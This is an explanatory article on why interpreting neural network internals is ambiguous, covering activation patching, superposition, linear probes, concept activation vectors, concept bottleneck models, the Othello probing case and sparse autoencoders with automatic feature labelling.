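# Ambiguity in Mapping Neural Network Internals to Concepts

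## Where ambiguity enters when researchers read a neural network

A neural network takes an input encoded as numbers, such as a sentence or a picture, and multiplies and adds those numbers in stages to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. People design the stages and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers the network multiplies by. It is therefore possible to see every number in a network without knowing what any of them is for. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers stand for and what computation they carry out, but the same numbers often fit several answers.

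### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

Each stage is a layer. For a given input, each part of a layer produces a number or a list of numbers, called its activation. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's activations, so a layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers per input, which together define a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons treated as one unit, such as 0.8 times neuron 12 plus 0.6 times neuron 40. The dot product measures how strongly a direction is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results. Networks also need steps that are not just multiplying and adding. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

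The language models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's stream separately with the help of a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Both kinds of part add their output to what is already there:

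stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP block

Whatever one part of the network adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later part cancels it, so the stream at any depth is a sum of contributions that a researcher can study separately. The stream is also crowded, because a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

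One source of ambiguity is the choice of coordinates for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a network with different numbers inside but the same behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything. Inside an MLP block, a rotation would change the result because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons there are at least candidates for meaningful units.

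### Concepts and features

A concept is a category that a person or a model can apply to inputs, such as "cat". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts, and says it need not have a human name. A network that predicts protein structures may well sort its inputs by categories that nobody has named.

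"Feature" is a more ambiguous term. Broadly, it means a direction or other unit that a method picks out and that researchers propose as standing for something. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature predict when its concept is present, and that altering it change the related behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, counting any subspace of the activations (possibly after a change of coordinates) as a feature and leaving experiments to determine whether it means anything. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace a further confusion to the failure to distinguish what philosophers call the vehicle, the thing inside the network, from the content, the property of the input that it represents. People use "feature" for both. A "Golden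 Gate Bridge feature" can therefore mean a list of numbers or the bridge itself, and some disputes about how many features a model has may only be about the word.

### Correlation and intervention

Researchers have two kinds of evidence about a unit. They can watch when it becomes active, which gives correlations, or they can alter it and see what changes.

Joshi and colleagues use a language model that refuses harmful requests to illustrate the gap between decoding a behavior from activations and showing that those activations cause it. Suppose one can predict refusal from the activations in some layer. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer produces it, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and refusal. Now suppose a researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes. This is stronger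 evidence that the activations affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. It still does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on some other input. Zero is the easiest choice, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that using it typically pushes a network outside the range of activations it was trained with. If the output then breaks, the unusual value may be more to blame than the loss of the component.

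Patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another, chosen input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation swapped in, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The researcher repeats this for each component in the network. Both prompts are in English and ask for the location of a landmark, so the procedure finds components that deal with which landmark it is. If the saved activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, it instead finds components that deal with the language of the prompt, so a patching result always depends on the contrast the researcher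 chose.

The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose a behaviour depends on component C, which switches on only if A and B are both on. The researcher has a clean prompt, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. Putting A's clean activation into the corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still off. Putting A's corrupted activation into the clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, the first swap restores the behaviour and the second does not break it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring a behaviour as a test of whether a component is sufficient for it, and breaking it as a test of whether the component is necessary. Neither result implies the other. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists more choices that researchers often leave unstated, including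 the replacement value and the measure of success. A claim that a component matters is incomplete without these choices and the direction of the swap.

### Four questions that can each have several answers

A hypothetical small language model answers passengers' messages for a ferry company. When a message mentions a storm, the activations of neurons 12 and 40 in one layer both rise, and the model replies that the evening sailing is cancelled. A researcher wants to describe what is happening inside the model.

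Ambiguity enters when researchers choose which parts of a network to treat as units. Neurons 12 and 40 could be two units, their sum could be one unit, or the whole layer could be one. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, though much writing in the field assumes it does. By comparison, biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which of these is the real level.

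*What does a unit stand for?* Suppose the researcher settles on the sum. It is high for messages about storms, but storms, high waves and cancellations nearly always occur together in the company's archive, so it might stand for any of the three. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can describe a component by what activates it or by what it does downstream, and recommends doing both. Here, the inputs that activate the sum suggest "storm", but its downstream effects suggest "cancelled".

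The units could carry out different computations and still produce the same replies. The model may have a direct link from storm words to "cancelled", or it may estimate wave height and compare that with a limit for the ship. Both would give the same reply to every message in the archive. Researchers usually describe a proposed computation as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is meant to account for the behaviour.

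Researchers can agree on what content the activations carry and still be unsure what stance the model takes towards it. If the content is "the evening ferry is cancelled", the model could be treating it as true, echoing a passenger's worry, or supposing it for a story the passenger asked for. Philosophers call such stances propositional attitudes.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A researcher could know exactly which neurons to alter to get a different reply without knowing whether those neurons represent waves or cancellations.

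### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Single neurons are the obvious units to try, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied a model that makes predictions from tables of hospital data and looked for neurons that respond to only one category of diagnosis. The most selective neuron scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 would mean perfectly exclusive, and most neurons showed no marked preference.

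The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in tiny networks that had to compress several features into a few dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when features were often active, but kept more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rarely active. The directions of five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon.

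Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Features a, b and c have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

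| Active features | Raw readings of a, b, c | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the other two read −0.5, and the ReLU removes these errors, so storing a third feature does no harm. With two active at full strength, the ReLU still leaves the right pair, but each reads at half its true value. If one of the pair is much weaker, the ReLU removes it too, and the result is the same as for a alone at 0.8. With all three equally active, the contributions cancel and the activation is the same as for no features at all. This is why superposition helps only when features are sparse, that is, seldom active together.

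The activations themselves are also ambiguous. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount doesn't change the activation. For example, a = 1, b = 0.4, c = 0 gives the same activation as a = 1.5, b = 0.9, c = 0.5. An analyst who assumes that at most two features are active gets a single answer, but the activation itself doesn't rule out the other set of values.

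Each neuron in the example is polysemantic. The first rises for a and falls for b and c. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons represent just two features, at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees away from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, although there was room for each feature to have its own neuron. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features rather than the behaviour of neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. The toy networks show that it can happen, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to think there is plenty of room for it, because the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if only a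 few are active at a time.

### Vague, unknown, or without a single answer

Two researchers who disagree about the ferry model may be in any of three situations, and it helps to know which.

The concept may be vague. "Storm" has no precise boundary, so if a unit is half active for a gale, experimenting on the network cannot help researchers determine whether a gale is a storm. They can resolve this by agreeing on a minimum wind speed.

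Researchers may instead be unsure whether the model links storms directly to cancellations or estimates the waves first. They can test this with a message about a storm over a sheltered harbour with flat water, which should get different replies under the two proposals.

There may also be no single answer to find. The rotated residual stream is a clear example because the two versions of the network behave the same on every input, so no test of behaviour could favour one set of coordinates. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a group of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that meets the stated criteria.

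It can be hard to tell whether a question has an unknown answer or no answer at all, because the judgement depends on which tests are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. For the rotation, there is a proof that no test can distinguish the alternatives. For most questions about trained networks, researchers know only that the tests so far have not settled the matter, which is compatible with either possibility. Williams and colleagues add that several ways of dividing up a network may each be right for a different purpose, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception, in which case no amount of testing would resolve the disagreement.

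### Five frameworks

Researchers have developed five broad ways of working under these conditions.

- Testing for chosen concepts starts from a category that a person has named and asks whether the activations carry it, usually by means of a probe, a small classifier trained to read the concept from them.
- Extracting concepts leaves the proposing to an algorithm, most often a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned list that people or other models then try to label.
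- Ascribing beliefs and goals treats the network as a holder of propositional attitudes and asks which ones best fit its internals and behaviour.
- Tracing circuits looks for the components and connections that produce a particular behaviour.
- Judging explanations by use sets aside the search for the one correct reading and asks whether an explanation helps somebody predict, monitor or change what the network does.

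## Testing for concepts that people choose in advance

Researchers can limit ambiguity by choosing a concept before looking inside the network. To test whether the ferry model represents storms, a researcher can collect messages that mention a storm and messages that don't, then check whether the model's activations separate the two groups. The examples roughly define "storm", so the remaining question is whether the network encodes it.

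### Linear probes

The standard tool is the linear probe. The researcher runs the labelled messages through the network, without changing its weights, and saves the activations of one layer. The probe takes the dot product of the activations a with a list of weights w and adds a constant b:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A positive score counts as "storm". Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant until its outputs match the labels as well as possible, and the researcher then tests it on messages not used in training. If the probe does well, a weighted sum of that layer's neurons is enough to recover the label. Researchers have used the same method for parts of speech, positions on a map and whether a statement is true.

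A nonlinear probe has its own layer of neurons between the activations and the answer. It can recover information that no weighted sum could, but it needs more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on activations from six language models, with 300 examples per test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the nonlinear probe scored more than 0.005 higher in only 4 of 72 settings.

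### Concept activation vectors

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a layer, but not whether it matters for the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to measure that, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For example, a researcher can use it to find out how much stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras.

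1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer.
2. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, pointing to the striped side. It consists of the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, and is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra picture, work out how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny step along this vector. This is the directional derivative. It equals the dot product of the vector with the gradient, the list that gives the rate at which the zebra score rises with each neuron.
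4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive.

The calculation below uses invented numbers for the ferry model. The layer has two neurons, the vector for "storm" is (0.8, 0.6), and the researcher has five messages whose right answer is "cancelled".

| Message | Gradient of the "cancelled" score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
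| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |
| 5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. Only the signs count, so message 2 contributes as much as message 1, although the concept's effect is 22 times smaller for message 2. A high score therefore means that the concept has a positive effect for most inputs, but not that the effect is large.

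Any two sets of pictures will give a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They also tested the method in a case where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained networks on pictures with sometimes wrong captions written into them, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The method's scores closely tracked the results of this caption test.

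### Concept bottleneck models

Both methods look for a concept in a finished network, which may not have learned it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead built networks that have to use the chosen concepts. The first stage predicts the concepts from the input, and the second stage predicts the answer from those predictions alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is how severe the arthritis is.

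There are three ways to train the stages. An independent bottleneck trains the second stage on the true concept labels, while a sequential bottleneck trains it on the first stage's predictions. A joint bottleneck trains both stages together and penalises errors in both the predicted concepts and the final answer.

Koh and colleagues tested these on x-rays with 10 clinical concepts and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the joint bottleneck was slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. On the birds, it was somewhat worse, misidentifying 19.9% against the ordinary network's 17.5%, while the independent bottleneck misidentified 24.0%. Users can also correct the concept values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that one value, and the answer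 will update. In simulations, such corrections improved accuracy considerably.

Linear probes did not recover these concepts well from ordinary networks. On the standard bird classifier, they got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

### The case for choosing first

The main advantage of choosing a concept in advance is that the researcher's hypothesis can fail. If nobody can train a probe to detect storms reasonably well from any layer, that counts against the idea that the model represents storms in a simple form. A researcher who instead starts with the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and then tries to name them, will nearly always find a name.

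The results are also easy to discuss with people who know the subject but not the network. Kim and colleagues examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease and found that aneurysms had a high score for the mild grade, though doctors associate them with a more severe grade. The model did often rate mild cases as too severe, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give aneurysms less weight.

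The tests also require little data. In one case, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that features from sparse autoencoders do not consistently outperform simple linear methods at detecting a known concept.

### What a high probe score can mean

A probe can succeed for several reasons, and only some of them concern the network. For example, the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only get them right by memorising which tag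 goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy seem to mean little, given how well it can memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

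*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks rely on the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the activations, so any success must come from the probe itself. But each random label depends only on the word's identity, which activations often preserve. Researchers now tend to tailor the control to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would work. Early activations worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

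A second possibility is that the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, the score that a simple classifier gets from surface features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible. What counts is how much of the gap the probe closes:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes can read the location of places from the language model Llama 2, a well-known result. For places around the world, the larger version's probe accounts for 0.91 of the variation in location, while the spelling of the names alone accounts for 0.61. The probe therefore recovers 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a ceiling set at 1. For places within New York City, spelling alone scores 0.33 and the probes score 0.22 and 0.36, so there is no sign of a map beyond what borough names and street numbers reveal. Garg also examined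 probes that identify a user's age, gender, education and social class with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that sees only the text of the conversations is 92–98% accurate. The model may still represent these traits, but the probes' scores cannot establish that, because the conversations were written to reveal them.

A linear probe may succeed even on a network with random weights. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that with enough random features, nearly any smooth quantity is a weighted sum of some of them. In their simulation, about 100 random features were enough for a nearly perfect linear readout of two variables. They suggest also predicting the activations from the variables. At a width of 1,024, the variables accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations of one trained network but only about 20% in a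 random one. But in a large model that represents thousands of things, each can account for only a small share of the activity, so a low score doesn't mean that the concept is missing.

Finally, the activations may contain a concept that the network doesn't use. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a clothing classifier trained on pictures tinted in ten colours. When the colours were random, and so didn't help with the task, a linear probe could still read them from the activations. Control tasks and floors can't detect this problem, because they only test whether the information is really there. The usual reply is that probing is only a first step, which researchers should follow with an intervention.

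### Examples that fit more than one concept

Labelled examples can leave it unclear which concept a probe detects. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of descriptions matched with the set of objects that satisfy all of them. In a small illustrative table in the paper, "zero" and "even" are true of exactly the same objects, so even a perfectly accurate probe trained on that table could be detecting either one. Adding a 2 to the table would distinguish them, because 2 is even but not zero.

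In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at things doesn't settle what a word refers to. Where people see an aeroplane, a network may detect only a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures of CEOs showed suits.

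This problem is different from ordinary sampling error, which more data can reduce. Concept activation vectors vary with the random pictures used to train them. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that this variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pictures, so using four times as many cuts it to about a quarter. But adding more pictures of CEOs in suits would only make the vector represent suits more consistently.

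Examples that contain one candidate concept without another do help. For the ferry model, these would include storms over a sheltered harbour and high waves on a sunny day. Räz recommends using synthetic datasets for this purpose and combining several methods. If researchers don't know which concepts the probe might confuse, they can rescale the activations before training it so that all directions vary equally. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found that this makes probes less likely to rely on a misleading cue just because it varies a lot. Rescaling can't help if the cue and the concept always occur together.

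### Leakage in bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck can still be ambiguous, even though its answer has to pass through the named concepts. Its units usually carry a number between 0 and 1, and that number can contain information beyond the concept, which is called leakage. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and the "black wings" unit gives 0.98 for crows and 0.90 for ravens. Both values mean "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart.

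*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy above the best possible using only the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 87%, the extra 7 points come from other information. Leakage can also make human corrections backfire, because someone who changes a raven's score from 0.90 to 1 erases the signal that identified it as a raven.

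A more fine-grained measure, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, asks how much more a predicted concept ĉ reveals about the answer y than the true concept c does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.05 for a standard bottleneck in a single training run and about 0.1 for two newer designs. A fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image. A model can therefore have a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the answer.

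A long list of sensibly named concepts might give high accuracy for reasons unrelated to the names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if the classes are linearly separable in a network's image representation, they very probably stay separable when the "concepts" are random directions, provided there are enough of them relative to the number of dimensions.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traced the problem to graded concept values but warned that allowing only 0 or 1 may not remove it. Another drawback is that a strict bottleneck discards whatever the concept list leaves out. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the independent bottleneck, whose second stage learned from true yes-or-no labels, had the second-highest error rate, after the sequential bottleneck.

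A unit can also predict its concept accurately from the wrong evidence. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe bottlenecks that still predict a concept when the relevant part of the picture is hidden. The bird data may encourage this, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. A network can then predict the beak's attributes correctly by recognising the species. Some newer designs avoid the cost of human labels by using another AI model to match concepts to pictures. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that these labels are only as reliable as that model and may not match what an individual picture shows.

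### The network that learned Othello

The best-known case in which the choice of concept decided the result involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves such as "A4". The model was never given the board or the rules, but after training on 20 million random games, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

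They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error rate on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. The network seemed to keep track of the board but not to represent it linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried different labels on the same network, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

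| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 meaning black and −1 meaning white. No weighted sum can separate the black cases from the white ones. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have their midpoint at (0, 0), and so do the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear score that was positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones would therefore have to be both positive and negative at (0, 0). A nonlinear probe can compute the product itself, so some of the computation credited to the network was taking place in the probe.

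There are good reasons to think that the network works with something closer to "mine" and "yours" than to disc colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on whose disc is whose. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, and when they pushed the activations along the probe's directions, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Garg's floor also supports this view. A classifier that is given who placed each disc but ignores flipping gets 80% of the colours right, better than the linear colour probe. For "mine" and "yours", a similar classifier gets 81%, far below the linear probe's 99%.

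Both sets of labels correctly describe the board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them, but they differ in how much computation the probe must do. A claim such as "the board is not linearly represented" is therefore incomplete without specifying the labels used for the probe. A probe may fail just because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

The newer labels have held up well. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that they also work for networks trained on variants of Othello, including networks that learned several variants at once. But the labels don't establish that the network has a general understanding of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained Othello networks further on small, unfamiliar tasks, and the way the networks generalised did not follow the state of the board.

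### Finding only what was looked for

Somebody had to think of testing "mine" and "yours", because the low scores for black and white did not point to them. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that picking the best explanation from a list is not much use if the true one isn't on it. People can list the plausible ways to describe an Othello board, but they are much less likely to do so for a model of protein structures. Choosing concepts in advance gives results with a fairly clear meaning, but the search can't turn up a concept that nobody thought to test.

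## Extracting concepts with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use an algorithm to find candidate units and name the units afterwards. With the ferry model, they would not have to guess beforehand whether to look for storms, waves or cancellations. The algorithm would produce a list of directions from the activations for every message in the archive. People would then read the messages that activate each direction and try to work out what those messages have in common. The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first.

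### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into the strengths of a much larger number of features, then rebuilds the activations from those strengths. The list of feature directions is its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a typical version. The encoder computes the strength fᵢ of each feature from the activations x:

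fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant, so each feature has something like its own linear probe, followed by a ReLU. The difference is that nobody supplies labels. The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds the directions together, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant list c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible on average:

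loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K strongest features for each input, and a BatchTopK autoencoder keeps K per input on average.

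### Why sparsity is supposed to help

When a dictionary has more features than the layer has neurons, there are usually infinitely many ways to write the same activations. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, the strengths a = 1, b = 0.4, c = 0 gave the same activation as a = 1.5, b = 0.9, c = 0.5. The first set adds up to 1.4 and the second to 2.9, so the penalty selects the first. The superposition hypothesis supports this choice. If a network can store many features only because few are active at a time, a description with few active features is more likely to match what the network does.

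The penalty also affects which directions enter the dictionary. Suppose the ferry model's layer has only neurons 12 and 40, storm messages give activations of (4, 3), and refund messages give (0, 2). One possible dictionary treats each neuron as a feature, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another has the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1).

| Message | Activations | Strengths in the first dictionary | Strengths in the second dictionary |
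|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | (4, 3) | 4 and 3 | 5 and 0 |
| Refund | (0, 2) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Sum of strengths | | 9 | 7 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both messages exactly, and all the directions have length 1. The penalty is 9λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the second, which represents the joint rise of the two neurons as one unit. This result depends on the archive, because the second dictionary couldn't rebuild a message that raised neuron 12 alone without a negative strength, which the ReLU rules out.

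### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

By early 2024, sparse autoencoders had worked on small language models, but it was unclear whether they would work on a large commercial one. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the real ones. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

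In the largest dictionary, nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature was also the most active, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, known as Golden Gate Claude.

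The Golden Gate Bridge feature's name describes its strongest activations, but the feature was also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active, so the name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the weak activations might reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the bridge is present, that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the name might be slightly wrong. They are not too concerned, because the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. That is reasonable for steering the model, but less so for using the feature as a detector, because even weak false alarms matter.

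Templeton and colleagues noticed that another feature was active on a misspelled variable in some Python code, so it could have represented typos, Python errors or code errors in general. They narrowed this down with more examples. The feature was also active for the same mistake in two other programming languages and for division by zero, but not for a typo in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code. Pushing its activation far below zero made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that the code would have produced without the bug. As with probes, the useful examples fit one candidate concept but not another, although here the researchers found the feature before they had any candidates.

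The features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. Of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

### Automatic labelling

Nobody can read examples for 34 million features. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to automate this task and used it on about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Researchers have since applied it to autoencoder features too.

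1. Run a large collection of text through the network and save the excerpts on which the unit is most active.
2. Show these excerpts, with the activations marked, to a language model and ask it to write a short label.
3. Give a language model the label and other excerpts, without the activations, and ask it to predict how active the unit will be on each token.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

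Templeton and colleagues used this procedure to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as the labelling model. On average, the labels predicted the features' activations much better than the neurons'.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good label, though. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels that had scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. It used one set of sentences to check whether each neuron was active on words that fit its label, and another to check whether the label covered the words on which the neuron was active.

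The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit their labels, so many labels were too broad. A neuron labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" but not on "magenta", and one labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The labels covered only 50% of the words on which the neurons were active, so many were also too narrow. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels with higher original scores did no better in this test (correlation −0.1).

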